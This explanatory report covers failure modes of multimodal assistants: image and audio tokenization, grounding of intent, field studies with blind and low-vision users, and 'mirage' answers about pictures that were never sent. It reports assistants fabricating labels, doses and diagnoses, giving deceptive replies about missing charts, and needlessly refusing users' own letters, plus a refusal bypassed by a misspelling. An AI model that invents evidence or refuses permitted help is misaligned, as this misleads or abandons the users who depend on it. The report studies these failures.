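# Failure modes of multimodal assistants and how they ground user intent in images and audio

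## How an assistant turns pictures, sounds and words into an answer

A multimodal assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational AI system that accepts images, audio or video as well as text. People photograph a form and ask what to write in it, or ask a question aloud while filming the scene with a phone. The assistant may describe an object that is not in the picture, answer a different question from the one the user asked, or refuse a harmless request. Finding where such a failure starts requires knowing how the assistant turns the input into an answer.

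The central component of a multimodal assistant is a language model, a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each converted into a list of numbers) and computes which token is likely to come next. A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model so that it can write answers about pictures. An audio-language model uses an audio encoder in the same way, so it receives the sound itself and not only a transcript. Developers usually train the language model first and attach the encoders afterwards, and this order affects several of the failures covered in this report.

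### From pixels to words

Software first cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a tutorial on multimodal models, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels as an example. An encoder then turns each patch into a list of numbers and adjusts each list based on the others, so a blue patch can be coded as part of a bottle cap.

A much smaller network, the projector, converts the encoder's output into the format of word tokens. In the notation of *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), the encoder f maps an image x to patch vectors V = f(x), and the projector P maps those to visual tokens Ṽ = P(V). The system then joins the visual tokens and the text tokens T into one sequence, X = [Ṽ, T]. The language model processes X by self-attention, which updates each token's numbers with a weighted mixture of other tokens' numbers.

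The model then starts writing the answer by giving every entry in its vocabulary a probability. The software picks one entry, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Nothing in this loop forces a word to depend on the visual tokens, and the sentence is just as fluent when they have little influence. This is why a model can produce a mirage (a confident description of an image that was never supplied).

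An image can lose detail before it reaches the language model. In Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and averaging then reduces these to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which can hold a whole word of small print. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that compresses less, using a trained network to merge four neighbouring patch features into one token. That model also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, to preserve fine detail as well as the overall scene.

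The developer guides for commercial assistants explain how to calculate the number of patches in an image. Anthropic's *Vision* gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels, so a photo of 2000 by 1500 pixels becomes 72 × 54 = 3,888 visual tokens on Claude 4.7 and later models. Older Claude models first shrink the same photo to 1269 by 952 pixels and use 1,564 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and by default does not resize a photo of this size.

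Some recent designs drop parts of this chain. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model with no internal encoder. A separate tokenizer first converts each picture into codes from a list of 131,072 and each recording into codes from a list of 4,096. These codes are in the same vocabulary as the words. The paper contrasts this design with Gemma 4 12B, which projects raw patches and raw audio straight into the language model. In all these designs, the language model receives only the tokens, so it cannot recover anything lost in the conversion.

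### Two routes for sound

The older way to build a voice assistant is a pipeline in which one model transcribes the speech, a language model answers the transcript, and a third model reads the answer aloud. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that this arrangement added delay and "ignored cues such as tone and pacing". A plain transcript also omits sounds such as a speaker's sigh or an alarm in the background.

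The audio-language model described in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each pitch band holds from moment to moment. An audio encoder condenses the chart into one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound, and these tokens join the sequence as visual tokens do. A language model called the Thinker writes the reply, and a second model, the Talker, speaks it. Gemini uses a finer rate of 32 tokens per second of sound, and Google's *Audio understanding* lists birdsong and sirens among the sounds it can process. Gemini merges all audio channels into one, so stereo information is lost.

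Pipelines remain in use, and OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends one when a business wants to store the transcript or run policy checks on it before the assistant answers. The newest systems combine the two routes. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026 according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026), listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to a reasoning model in the background. A developer can connect an existing text workflow as that background system, but tone of voice then reaches the reasoning stage only if the voice model describes it in words.

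### What training adds, and why text carries most of it

A model that only predicts likely text will not reliably answer questions, and may follow a question with another question. Instruction training shows it many requests paired with good replies, so that it learns to answer. Safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests. This sets a refusal threshold, which is how harmful a request must seem before the model refuses it.

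Text dominates the early stages of training. Qwen3-VL starts from a finished language model, and its developers first trained only the merging network, on about 67 billion tokens. They then trained the whole model, keeping text-only data in the mixture to protect its language ability. *DV-SFT* (2026) points out that standard training scores a model only on its text tokens, even when the examples contain pictures, so the visual tokens improve only as far as they help to predict text. Training the visual tokens directly, by labelling each one with the word printed in its patch, beat standard training on all seven benchmarks in the comparison, which had evidently left some visual detail unlearned.

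Some developers now deliberately leave images out of instruction training. *Mage-VL* (2026) replaced visual instruction data with text-only mathematics and code, then applied reinforcement learning with images, and reports a higher average over 24 image benchmarks than the usual training method. For audio, the Qwen team found that Qwen3.5-Omni replied clearly worse to spoken questions than to the same questions in writing, so they trained it to give its written-question replies to the spoken versions. This should make its replies to spoken requests more reliable, but it also teaches the model to treat a spoken request like a transcript, at least when the two versions share only their wording.

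Refusal appears to depend on text as well. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten open models and found that nine of them refused less than 26% of the time when a harmful image came with a harmless question. This is weak evidence on its own, since describing a disturbing photo may be appropriate. The stronger evidence is that refusals rose to between 10 and 60% when the researchers printed harmful text inside the image, apparently because the models read the words and this triggered the safety response they had learned from text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found compatible evidence in models' internal activity. A pattern that marks refusal, computed from text alone, also worked on images once the researchers had subtracted a component common to all kinds of pictures.

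An image has some effect of its own on whether a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attaching an image with no content made some open models stricter and others looser. These models learn to follow instructions and to refuse mostly, but not entirely, from text.

### Two senses of grounding

Research on these systems uses the word "grounding" in two senses. Perceptual grounding means that an answer depends on what the image or recording contains. An answer of "250 milligrams" is perceptually grounded if the assistant gives it because the label shows that amount, but not if the assistant guessed and happened to be right.

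Communicative grounding is an older concept that concerns people. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term for the process by which two parties come to believe that they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They treat uttering a sentence as only half of a contribution to a conversation, because the listener must then give some evidence of having understood it. The listener may not notice that anything was said, may notice but not hear it correctly, may hear it correctly but not understand it, or may understand what the speaker meant. In one of their examples, a person holding a photograph of a flower patch is asked for the colour of "this flower". The person points to check which flower the questioner means, then answers that it is off-yellow. They can see the flowers, but the two people still have to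 agree on which one they are talking about.

User intent is what the person wants to achieve with a request, and the words may not state it. A Marx Brothers scene that Clark and Brennan quote shows how it differs from communicative grounding. Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he misunderstands and replies that he is ticklish. She then asks where he lives, and he says, "I live with my brother." This time he has understood her words, and his answer may well be true, but it doesn't give her the address she wants.

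### Two bottles and one question

Suppose a parent photographs two bottles of fever syrup of the same brand, the left one for babies and the right one for children over six. The parent's hand rests against the left bottle. The feverish child is seven and is not in the picture. The parent asks, "Is this the one I need?"

A good reply might be that the bottle by the parent's hand is for babies, the other is for children over six, and the choice depends on who is ill. If the image is 2000 by 1500 pixels, a current Claude model would receive 3,888 visual tokens and a six-word question. Almost all the difficulty is in interpreting two of those words, "this" and "need".

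If the upload fails or the app drops the image, the language model gets only the six words. The image can also arrive with less detail. If the age range on the label is 20 pixels high in the original, an older Claude model's resizing shrinks it to about 13, and Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible.

An assistant may also receive the image but not use it in its answer. "Yes, that should be fine" is a plausible reply to this question with or without a photo. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in four open models. They posed small logic puzzles in which a fact such as "Bob is curious" appeared as a sentence, as synthetic speech or as a simple diagram, while the rule to apply to it was always in text. With irrelevant facts mixed in, average accuracy was 94.5% when all the facts were in text, 74.7% when they were in speech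 and 65.3% when they were in diagrams; guessing would have scored 25%. Yet the models recognised the facts reliably in every form, and asking them to state the facts before reasoning restored performance, so much of the loss came from failing to use facts they could recognise. These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and older than the assistants of late 2026, so the percentages should not be applied to those assistants, but the distinction between recognising a fact and using it should be. Text dominance, the tendency to follow text when it conflicts with the image or the sound, is a related weakness.

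Choosing the wrong bottle is a failure of communicative grounding. The model reads both labels correctly but takes "this" to mean the right-hand bottle, perhaps because its label faces the camera. A bare "yes" makes matters worse because it doesn't show the parent which bottle the assistant meant. An assistant in a chat window usually cannot point, but it can describe the bottle it means, as Clark and Brennan's speakers often do, with a phrase such as "the one by your hand".

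The assistant can miss the user's purpose even when it has done every earlier step correctly. It identifies the left bottle, confirms that it is fever medicine, and says yes without accounting for the child's age. The photo doesn't show the age, so a better encoder would not help. The assistant has to get the age from earlier in the conversation or by asking the parent.

The last failure is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request. Here, it identifies the right bottle in the picture but replies that it cannot advise on medicines. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) describes this gap between what a model represents internally and what it puts into its answer.

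### Three kinds of bad answer

The parent sees none of these stages, only the reply, which can fail in three ways. An ungrounded answer contains a hallucination, a detail that the image or recording does not support. An evasive answer withholds help that the assistant could properly have given. An unrelated answer may be accurate but does not address what the person asked or needed.

Evasive answers need careful judgment, because declining is sometimes correct. Abstention means declining because the evidence is insufficient, and it is the right response when the label is too blurred to read. A safety refusal means declining because the model, or a rule its developer set, treats the request as harmful. A clearer photo can resolve an abstention but not a refusal. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude refuses to name people in photos. The guide also warns that Claude might hallucinate on low-quality,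 rotated or very small images, where abstention would be better.

| Visible kind | Possible reply to the parent | Where it may have come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | "Yes, the label on that bottle says six and over." | No image arrived; resizing blurred the label; the answer did not use the image; the model read the other bottle |
| Evasive | "I can't help with this. Please ask a pharmacist." | Needless refusal; unwarranted abstention on a legible photo; a missing image that the reply does not mention |
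| Unrelated | "Both bottles contain fever syrup from the same brand." | The model missed the purpose; it did not settle what "this" referred to |

If the model was describing the right-hand bottle, every word of the ungrounded reply in the table is true, but a grader who assumes it was describing the left one will still record a hallucination. In that case, training the model to read labels better would not fix the error, because it already read the label correctly.

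One way to tell the causes apart is to change a single thing and ask again. Typing out the label tests whether the picture was the obstacle, naming the left bottle clarifies what "this" refers to, and adding "for my seven-year-old" supplies the purpose. If the model answers with the photo but refuses with a blank image in its place, that doesn't prove it used the photo, because a blank image can itself change how readily the model refuses.

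## What goes wrong in everyday use by blind and low-vision people

Blind and low-vision people use multimodal assistants to read letters, check food, find dropped earphones and match clothes. Studies of this use provide the best field evidence on how assistants handle ordinary requests. Mistakes are also more serious for these users, because someone who cannot see the photo may not notice that the reply is wrong.

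With apps for blind and low-vision people, such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, the user takes a photo, the app describes it, and the user can then ask questions about it. Many users hear the replies through a screen reader, software that reads text aloud.

### Two weeks of questions

The most detailed record is *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a Cornell University study of 20 people who used an iPhone app called VisionPal for two weeks in late 2024. Thirteen were blind and seven had low vision. The researchers built the app to resemble commercial ones and ran it on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For each new photo, the app prompted the model to write one sentence useful to a blind person. It sent the photo and the whole conversation again with every follow-up question. The participants made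 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions.

The researchers graded descriptions and answers separately. A description scored 3 if it contained no hallucinations, 2 if it contained one and 1 if it contained more than one. For the answers, they first excluded questions that the photo didn't hold enough evidence to settle, which left 549. They then sorted the app's responses to these into seven categories.

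| Category | What the app did | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answered fully and without error (deep blue and white) | 311 | 56.6% |
| Partially correct | Left something out but added nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partially incorrect | Mixed true and false details | 43 | 7.8% |
| Incorrect | Gave only false information (red and green) | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstained | Replied that it could not provide the information | 59 | 10.8% |
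| No response | Failed or timed out | 18 | 3.3% |
| Ignored | Talked about something else (how dramatic the wave looked) | 4 | 0.7% |

The study's overall error rate of 22.2% includes both incorrect and partially incorrect answers. The rate is 26% among the 468 questions that the app tried to answer.

These categories are worth keeping apart because they affect the user differently. After a timeout the user can try again, and after an abstention they know they still need the information, but a wrong answer comes with no sign that they do.

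The "abstained" category also includes safety refusals. None of its 59 responses was justified by a lack of evidence, because the researchers had already judged that the photo contained the answer. The shares exclude the 77 unanswerable questions, where declining would have been right. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues noticed that the app tended to answer confidently even when text was unreadable, and the 22.2% excludes any such false answers.

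All the participants were experienced users of such apps, so the results may overstate how well the apps work for beginners, who might take worse photos. The questions were also unevenly spread, with one person asking 65 and another only six. With 20 people, the exact percentages matter less than the large differences between kinds of task.

### Why a good description does not make a good helper

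The app's opening descriptions were much better than its answers. 91.8% of the descriptions contained no hallucination, and four contained more than one. In the team's earlier diary study of an app with an older captioning model, only 32% of 316 entries received the top accuracy score. That study used a stricter scale, based on whether a description matched what a person would say, but participants were also far more satisfied with the new app.

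Comparing the 91.8% of descriptions with nothing false in them to the 56.6% of answers that were correct exaggerates the gap, because an answer also had to be complete to count as correct. Only 8.2% of descriptions contained something false, compared with 26% of the answers given, which is still about three times the rate.

Much of this difference probably comes from who chooses the subject. A model describing a photo in one sentence can mention only the large, obvious things. A person who asks a question usually wants to know about something the description omitted, such as the sugar content on a packet or whether a sausage is cooked. One participant asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese. A description that mentioned only the cheese would have been accurate but useless to the participant. The app answered that there was no mould, but a friend standing nearby could see it.

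Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training also contributes. Developers tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer a plausible answer to an admission of uncertainty. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the study did not test it, and harder questions would produce some gap under any kind of training.

The researchers propose that developers teach models a separate "visual assistant" skill, made up of nine behaviours. These include finding out what the user is trying to do, telling them how to move the camera, handing over to a person when the model lacks expertise, and stating uncertainty in a form the user can act on. In their example of the last behaviour, the assistant is moderately confident that some fruit is ripe and suggests checking its softness and smell, which a blind person can do without help.

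### Labels, numbers and private letters

Users asked about text most often, and the app handled those questions worst. Of 156 requests to read text or graphics, it answered only 64 correctly or partially correctly. It gave false information in 54 cases (34.6%), twice the rate for all other questions combined, and abstained in 28. It correctly answered 77.1% of questions about visual features, such as the colour of a shirt. The model could evidently identify many details that its descriptions had left out, so follow-up questions were not a problem in themselves.

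Many of the reading errors involved numbers, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The model may have lost the small print when it converted the image to tokens, or it may have filled in what such labels usually contain. Diary entries cannot show which of these happened. Either way, the wrong number sounds as convincing as the correct one, and a user who asks for the dose presumably doesn't already know it.

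Most abstentions on text were refusals to read material that the model treated as sensitive, and they were inconsistent. The model fully transcribed a letter that one participant photographed, including details of his salary payments, but refused to give another participant similar information from his own mail. The app was also inconsistent about people's appearance. It repeatedly refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour, yet described two others' own appearance to them. Another participant accidentally got past the restriction by misspelling a request.

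The researchers attribute this to differences in content, wording and the composition of the photo. Random variation in the model's output may also have contributed, and the participants sent different letters. The privacy rule ends up reducing the user's privacy, because someone who cannot get an app to read their payslip has to show it to another person.

### Long answers to short questions

In the Cornell researchers' wave illustration, the fully correct answer also mentions beige boats in the foreground, which the question did not ask about. Their scheme does not penalize extra detail, even though such detail can itself be a failure for someone who has to listen to the whole reply.

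In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much text Be My AI, part of the volunteer-assistance app Be My Eyes, gives its users. Eleven blind people in the University of Maryland study used it for 55 interactions in the lab and 363 over ten days of daily life. In daily life, the median interaction contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. In the lab, the medians were 20 and 242. At 200 words a minute, 160 words take 48 seconds to hear, although many screen-reader users choose a faster speed. A sighted reader could skim the same text for the relevant phrase.

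The app's design made this worse because Be My AI did not accept a question along with the first photo, so it described the scene before users could explain what they wanted. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One of them, who was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room, complained that the app "gave me a bunch of information that I did not want". Another, searching for her television remote, would have preferred to hear only that it was not in the picture, so that she could take the next photo sooner.

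Some evaluators now treat length as an error. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether models can judge answers to blind users, lists errors that include invented objects, unsafe advice, and substantial irrelevant content that forces the user to listen longer.

Making every reply short would frustrate some users. VisionPal's opening descriptions were one sentence long, and a participant in the Cornell study wrote that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth". Participants in the Maryland study valued detail when finding their way around an unfamiliar room but wanted very little when in a hurry. Even a long answer can be incomplete. When one woman photographed a large restaurant menu, the app repeatedly left out whole sections. She suggested that it list the section headings and then ask which one she wanted.

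An answer can also be useless if following it requires sight. Be My AI often gave locations relative to the photo, such as the top left of the image, which is little help to a person who cannot see where the frame begins. Participants preferred directions relative to their own hand or a familiar object. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when blind people asked ChatGPT or Gemini for computer help, the assistants gave instructions that also required sight, such as to click the green button.

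### When the app misses the purpose

An app can also describe a photo well but omit what the user took the photo to find. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 Be My AI users and examined 50 of the app's descriptions, drawn from participants and social media. One user had posted a photo of eggs in a frying pan. The app described the pan, yolks and whites in detail but did not mention eggshell. When she asked whether there was any, it replied that there was a small piece near the bottom left of the broken yolk. In the previous section's terms, the app's perceptual grounding was adequate, but it failed to infer the user's intent.

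Six interviewees had similar trouble with dials on washing machines and thermostats. For one, the app recognised the thermostat on the wall but didn't give the current setting or any way to change it. Another user worked around this by asking exactly where the arrow was pointing.

The app sometimes gave unhelpful answers even when the user's goal was clear. A participant assembling a nine-piece puzzle asked for more information about the piece that belonged in the centre. The app replied that it was square, which was true of many of the pieces. A clarifying question would not have helped, because she had already explained what she needed.

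Eight participants struggled to aim the camera. Be My AI could report that a photo was blurry or cut off but couldn't explain how to fix it. One user recalled not knowing how to put a label in the frame when asked to. The Maryland participants had the same experience, and the advice they received included making sure the room was well lit. But when one of Xie and colleagues' participants forgot to turn on the lights, a human helper told her to switch them on. She expected that an AI would only have reported that the room was dark.

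These interviews show that such failures happen, but not how often. They also describe an early GPT-4 version of the app; the social media examples date from September 2023 to March 2024. The Maryland diary gives a rough idea of frequency. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues grouped its 363 interactions by length and outcome. Of these, 286 were short and successful by the user's own account. Another 53 were unsuccessful, usually because the photo lacked the necessary information. In one, a woman took three photos of a razor's box without capturing the instructions. The remaining 24 were long exchanges, with a median of about ten turns and mixed results.

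### How users steer the answers

The Maryland researchers taught their participants several ways to control the app's replies, then asked them to experiment at home, so the diary contains more steering than normal use would. Even so, participants mostly asked questions, which they found more natural than composing instructions.

One technique was to state the purpose behind a question. After some coaching, a participant who had first asked for grams of protein told the app she was on a low-carbohydrate diet and asked whether the food suited her. Two others saw no point in this at first but later named it as a favourite. One of them found that the app carried his purpose over to later photos in the same conversation, which saved him time.

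Nine participants broke a task into smaller questions, although nobody had taught them to. A woman looking for a box of food asked which shelf from the top it was on, then how far along it was and whether anything stood in front of it. Others asked the app to describe only one thing and leave out its surroundings. When one user explained that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame, the app switched to describing the target's position relative to nearby objects.

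One participant told the app that her next photo would show her hand touching a bottle, and asked whether she should move left, right, up or down. Like the pointing in Clark and Brennan's flower example, this gave her and the app a shared reference point, and she didn't need sight to use it.

In the lab, ten of the 11 participants liked the idea of describing an object's appearance to help the app find it, but such descriptions appeared in only 6.6% of the daily-life interactions recorded in diaries. One possible reason is that blind people may not know what their own belongings, such as a keyring, look like.

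Users also challenged answers that seemed wrong. When the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the label showed $69.99, and the app corrected itself. The new price was right, but the model may have repeated his suggestion without rereading the label, in which case it would also have accepted a wrong correction.

The researchers did not compare the same requests with and without steering, so these results do not show that steering makes answers more accurate. The longest exchanges involved the most steering and had mixed results, but people also try harder when a task is difficult. The study does show that users have to do much of the work. Be My AI did not save preferences between conversations, so a participant who always wanted to know about the marbling in meat had to ask each time.

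### Which mistakes users catch

People check answers against whatever other information they have. A participant in Xie and colleagues' interviews knew her home well enough to reject Be My AI's claim that certain objects were next to her dogs. Others felt for the object, asked a sighted person or tried a second app. Some of the Maryland participants repeated the question and trusted the answer more if it stayed the same. Repeating the question catches random errors, but a model that has lost a detail in converting the photo may make the same error every time.

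People check more carefully when the stakes are higher. Several Maryland participants would not rely on the app for medicines, and a person interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) planned to double-check anything of that kind. When errors were less important, participants in that study often blamed their own camera work or the lighting. Because this explanation is sometimes right, it is hard to abandon when it is wrong. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) summarises earlier research with a similar result, in which blind and low-vision people who believed a recognition tool were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones.

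Users' prior knowledge is their most dependable safeguard, but it helps them catch absurd errors more than plausible ones. One Maryland participant rejected an expiry date of February 2024 on a bag of salad because she knew it could not be that old. She would probably have missed a date that was wrong by three days. A participant in the interviews for *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a measurement error because he knew the subject, not because the system had expressed any doubt.

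The Cornell participants gave the app an average of 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust, and only 26 of 446 rated entries received one of the two lowest trust scores. Those low scores typically followed an error that the user had discovered by acting on the answer or asking someone who could see. The ratings therefore reflect mainly the errors that people noticed. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should assess perceived helpfulness, correctness and ease of checking separately. Success rates based on users' own reports need the same caution. In the Maryland lab, one participant rated a reply as helpful even though she had not managed to find the door with it.

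Participants trusted the app enough to identify medicines, confirm doses and look for allergens with it, although the Cornell researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on it alone. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking as accurate answers accumulated. Overlong replies may waste the listener's time and also make mistakes more believable. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a first analysis of 60 diary entries, cites an experiment by Huh and colleagues in which blind and low-vision people tended to find long answers plausible whether or not they were correct.

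A much larger survey suggests that some of these mistakes do harm. Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Quagmire*, surveyed 1,735 American adults for the American Foundation for the Blind between July and October 2025. Of the disabled respondents who used AI to describe images, 91 (roughly one in five) reported a mistake that had hurt them or made life harder, compared with about one in eleven nondisabled users. One person asked for the directions on a tube of ointment, and the AI answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another would have made serious errors on a tax return without a human check. People can almost never report a mistake they didn't notice, so the true figure could be higher.

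Disabled users in the survey were nevertheless more likely than nondisabled users to call the descriptions mostly accurate (56.3% versus 46.4%). For AI captions of speech, nondisabled users were more likely to say this. Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people detect caption errors more easily than description errors. A deaf person can't check a caption against the sound, just as a blind person can't check a description against the image, so being unable to check can't fully explain the difference. A bad caption is easier to notice because the text itself often looks wrong, while a false description usually reads normally.

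### Evidence on newer models

The survey covers the tools people were using in 2025 and does not separate old models from new. Tests of named newer models come mainly from benchmarks. *VIABench* (2026) used videos recorded by blind people and found GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro better than open models at correcting a question that did not match the scene. When a user asked how long a washing machine had left to run, both models either read out the time or explained how to move the camera until the display was legible. The open models tended to give instructions that only a sighted person could follow.

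This is an improvement on the thermostat failures that Be My AI users described, but a benchmark does not show what happens over two weeks of ordinary requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer current. A test closer to users' own needs, on a different kind of task, gave a less encouraging result. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), GPT-5 carried out 52.5% of the commands that blind participants gave for desktop programs, and Claude Sonnet carried out 48.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

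On 1 October 2026 Google began releasing Guided Vision, a Gemini Live feature that helps users aim the phone's camera, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*. The feature describes what the camera shows and gives spoken directions, such as to pan right, tilt down or step back. It could prevent failures like the one with the razor box, where the instructions were not in the picture. It would help less with the misread doses and cooking times in the Cornell diaries, because those photos already contained the correct information.

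## Answering without evidence, and learning to say "I can't tell"

An assistant can answer a question about a photo it never received, perhaps because the user forgot to attach it. In this failure, called a mirage, the assistant invents the whole picture rather than adding a false detail to one it did receive, as in an ordinary hallucination.

### Questions about pictures nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Mirage* (March 2026). They wrote Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about pictures, with ten in each of 20 categories such as X-rays, birds, licence plates and floor plans, and sent the questions to the models with no picture attached. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and the correct reply is that no X-ray is attached. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon,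 they added the sentence "Answer based on the image."

GPT-5 then graded every reply by whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. It averaged more than 60% for the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer versions of a model sometimes had a higher rate than older ones. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

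The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of the same non-existent newspaper as Spanish under one setting and Chinese under another. Comparing the replies shows that the details were invented, but a user normally sees only one reply.

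The grading method can undercount or overcount mirages. A reply that describes a picture but hedges does not count as a mirage, while a reply that declines to give medical advice might. The rates also come from the models' APIs. The same questions produced fewer mirages in the consumer apps, probably because the apps add safeguards, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" raised the apps' rates to similar levels. A message such as "I've attached the letter" might have the same effect when the upload has failed.

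### A lean towards disease

To see what medical findings a model invents, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image: a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They sent each request 200 times, changing only the random seed. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Commonly invented diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

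Each of these requests began with a false statement that one image was attached. The researchers included it to imitate the information that some apps add automatically, so the results apply best when an app records an attachment but loses the file. They don't show how often someone who forgets to attach a photo would receive a cancer diagnosis, and they cover only one model.

Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray in Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a structured radiology report and reported no acute abnormality. A patient who receives an invented all-clear may not seek the second opinion that an invented diagnosis would probably prompt.

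### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions without their pictures. In mirage mode, they sent the question without mentioning that the picture was missing. In guessing mode, they told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and give its reason. Accuracy was lower in guessing mode on all three benchmarks they used. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model scored higher in mirage mode in 23 subjects, higher in guessing mode in five, and the same in both modes in two.

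This result is strange because neither version includes a picture and the guessing prompt adds only true information. The researchers suggest that the model has two ways of working. When told that the picture is missing, it reasons cautiously from the text. Otherwise, it answers as if it had a picture, using patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing.

The comparison does not show that the model forms anything like an inner image. The added sentences say that the picture is gone, contradict an earlier instruction to answer from it, and request a written reason. Any of these changes could lower accuracy. A prompt may also work better the more closely it resembles benchmark questions from the model's training. Without any pictures, naming the benchmark in the prompt did raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two medical benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account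 of the mechanism is an inference.

Test designers often ask a model to guess answers without the picture, to find questions that don't need one. The result means they will miss some of these questions.

### Sight or compliance

A mirage cannot be a misperception, because there is no image to misperceive. The model's input contains no visual tokens, which is enough to show that the image is missing, but the answer does not reflect this. Every Phantom-0 question also assumes that an image is present. Since developers train assistants to do as users ask, the model may be going along with that false premise.

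Prompts that assert more strongly that a picture exists produce more mirages. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing than earlier models to answer questions about missing charts. Part of the cause was strict formatting instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to say that the chart was missing, and the model followed the format instead of abstaining. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction to answer directly raised an open model's mirage rate on blank and mismatched pictures from 44.7% to 89.9%.

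Training that rewards models for admitting when information is missing also has a large effect. For GPT-5, OpenAI removed important content such as the image from some training requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. When asked about charts that were not provided, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive replies 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor o3. This reward could hardly have worked if the model could not detect that the image was missing.

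The 9% figure seems to contradict Asadi and colleagues, who include GPT-5 among the models with high mirage rates. The two tests use different questions and graders, and OpenAI's covers a situation much like the one it trained the model to handle, so neither figure is a general rate for GPT-5.

Blank and mismatched pictures differ because the model does receive visual tokens and has to compare them with the question. Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and found that it answered as if the picture supported the question for 73.9% of all-black pictures, 37.5% of wrong pictures from the same domain (another chest X-ray, for example) and 23.7% of wrong pictures from a different domain. Weak visual perception can't easily explain why the model did worst on black pictures. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which does not count a reply as a mirage if it describes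 what the wrong picture shows.

Telling one chest X-ray from another does require perception, and sometimes more information than the picture contains. Two people who checked a sample of the replies disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with a same-domain picture, but on only 13 of 140 with a black one. Compliance therefore better explains mirages about missing or black pictures, while perception matters more when the wrong picture resembles the right one.

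### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model may ignore the correct picture and give the answer it would have given without it, and the wording can look the same whether or not it used the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process a request. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. The simplest kind computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations at one place in the network, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability.

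To label their examples, they asked the model each question with and without its picture. They labelled the with-picture reply mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if the model said it could not answer without the picture. To keep the probe from merely learning which topics produce mirages, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and kept pairs in which one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another did not.

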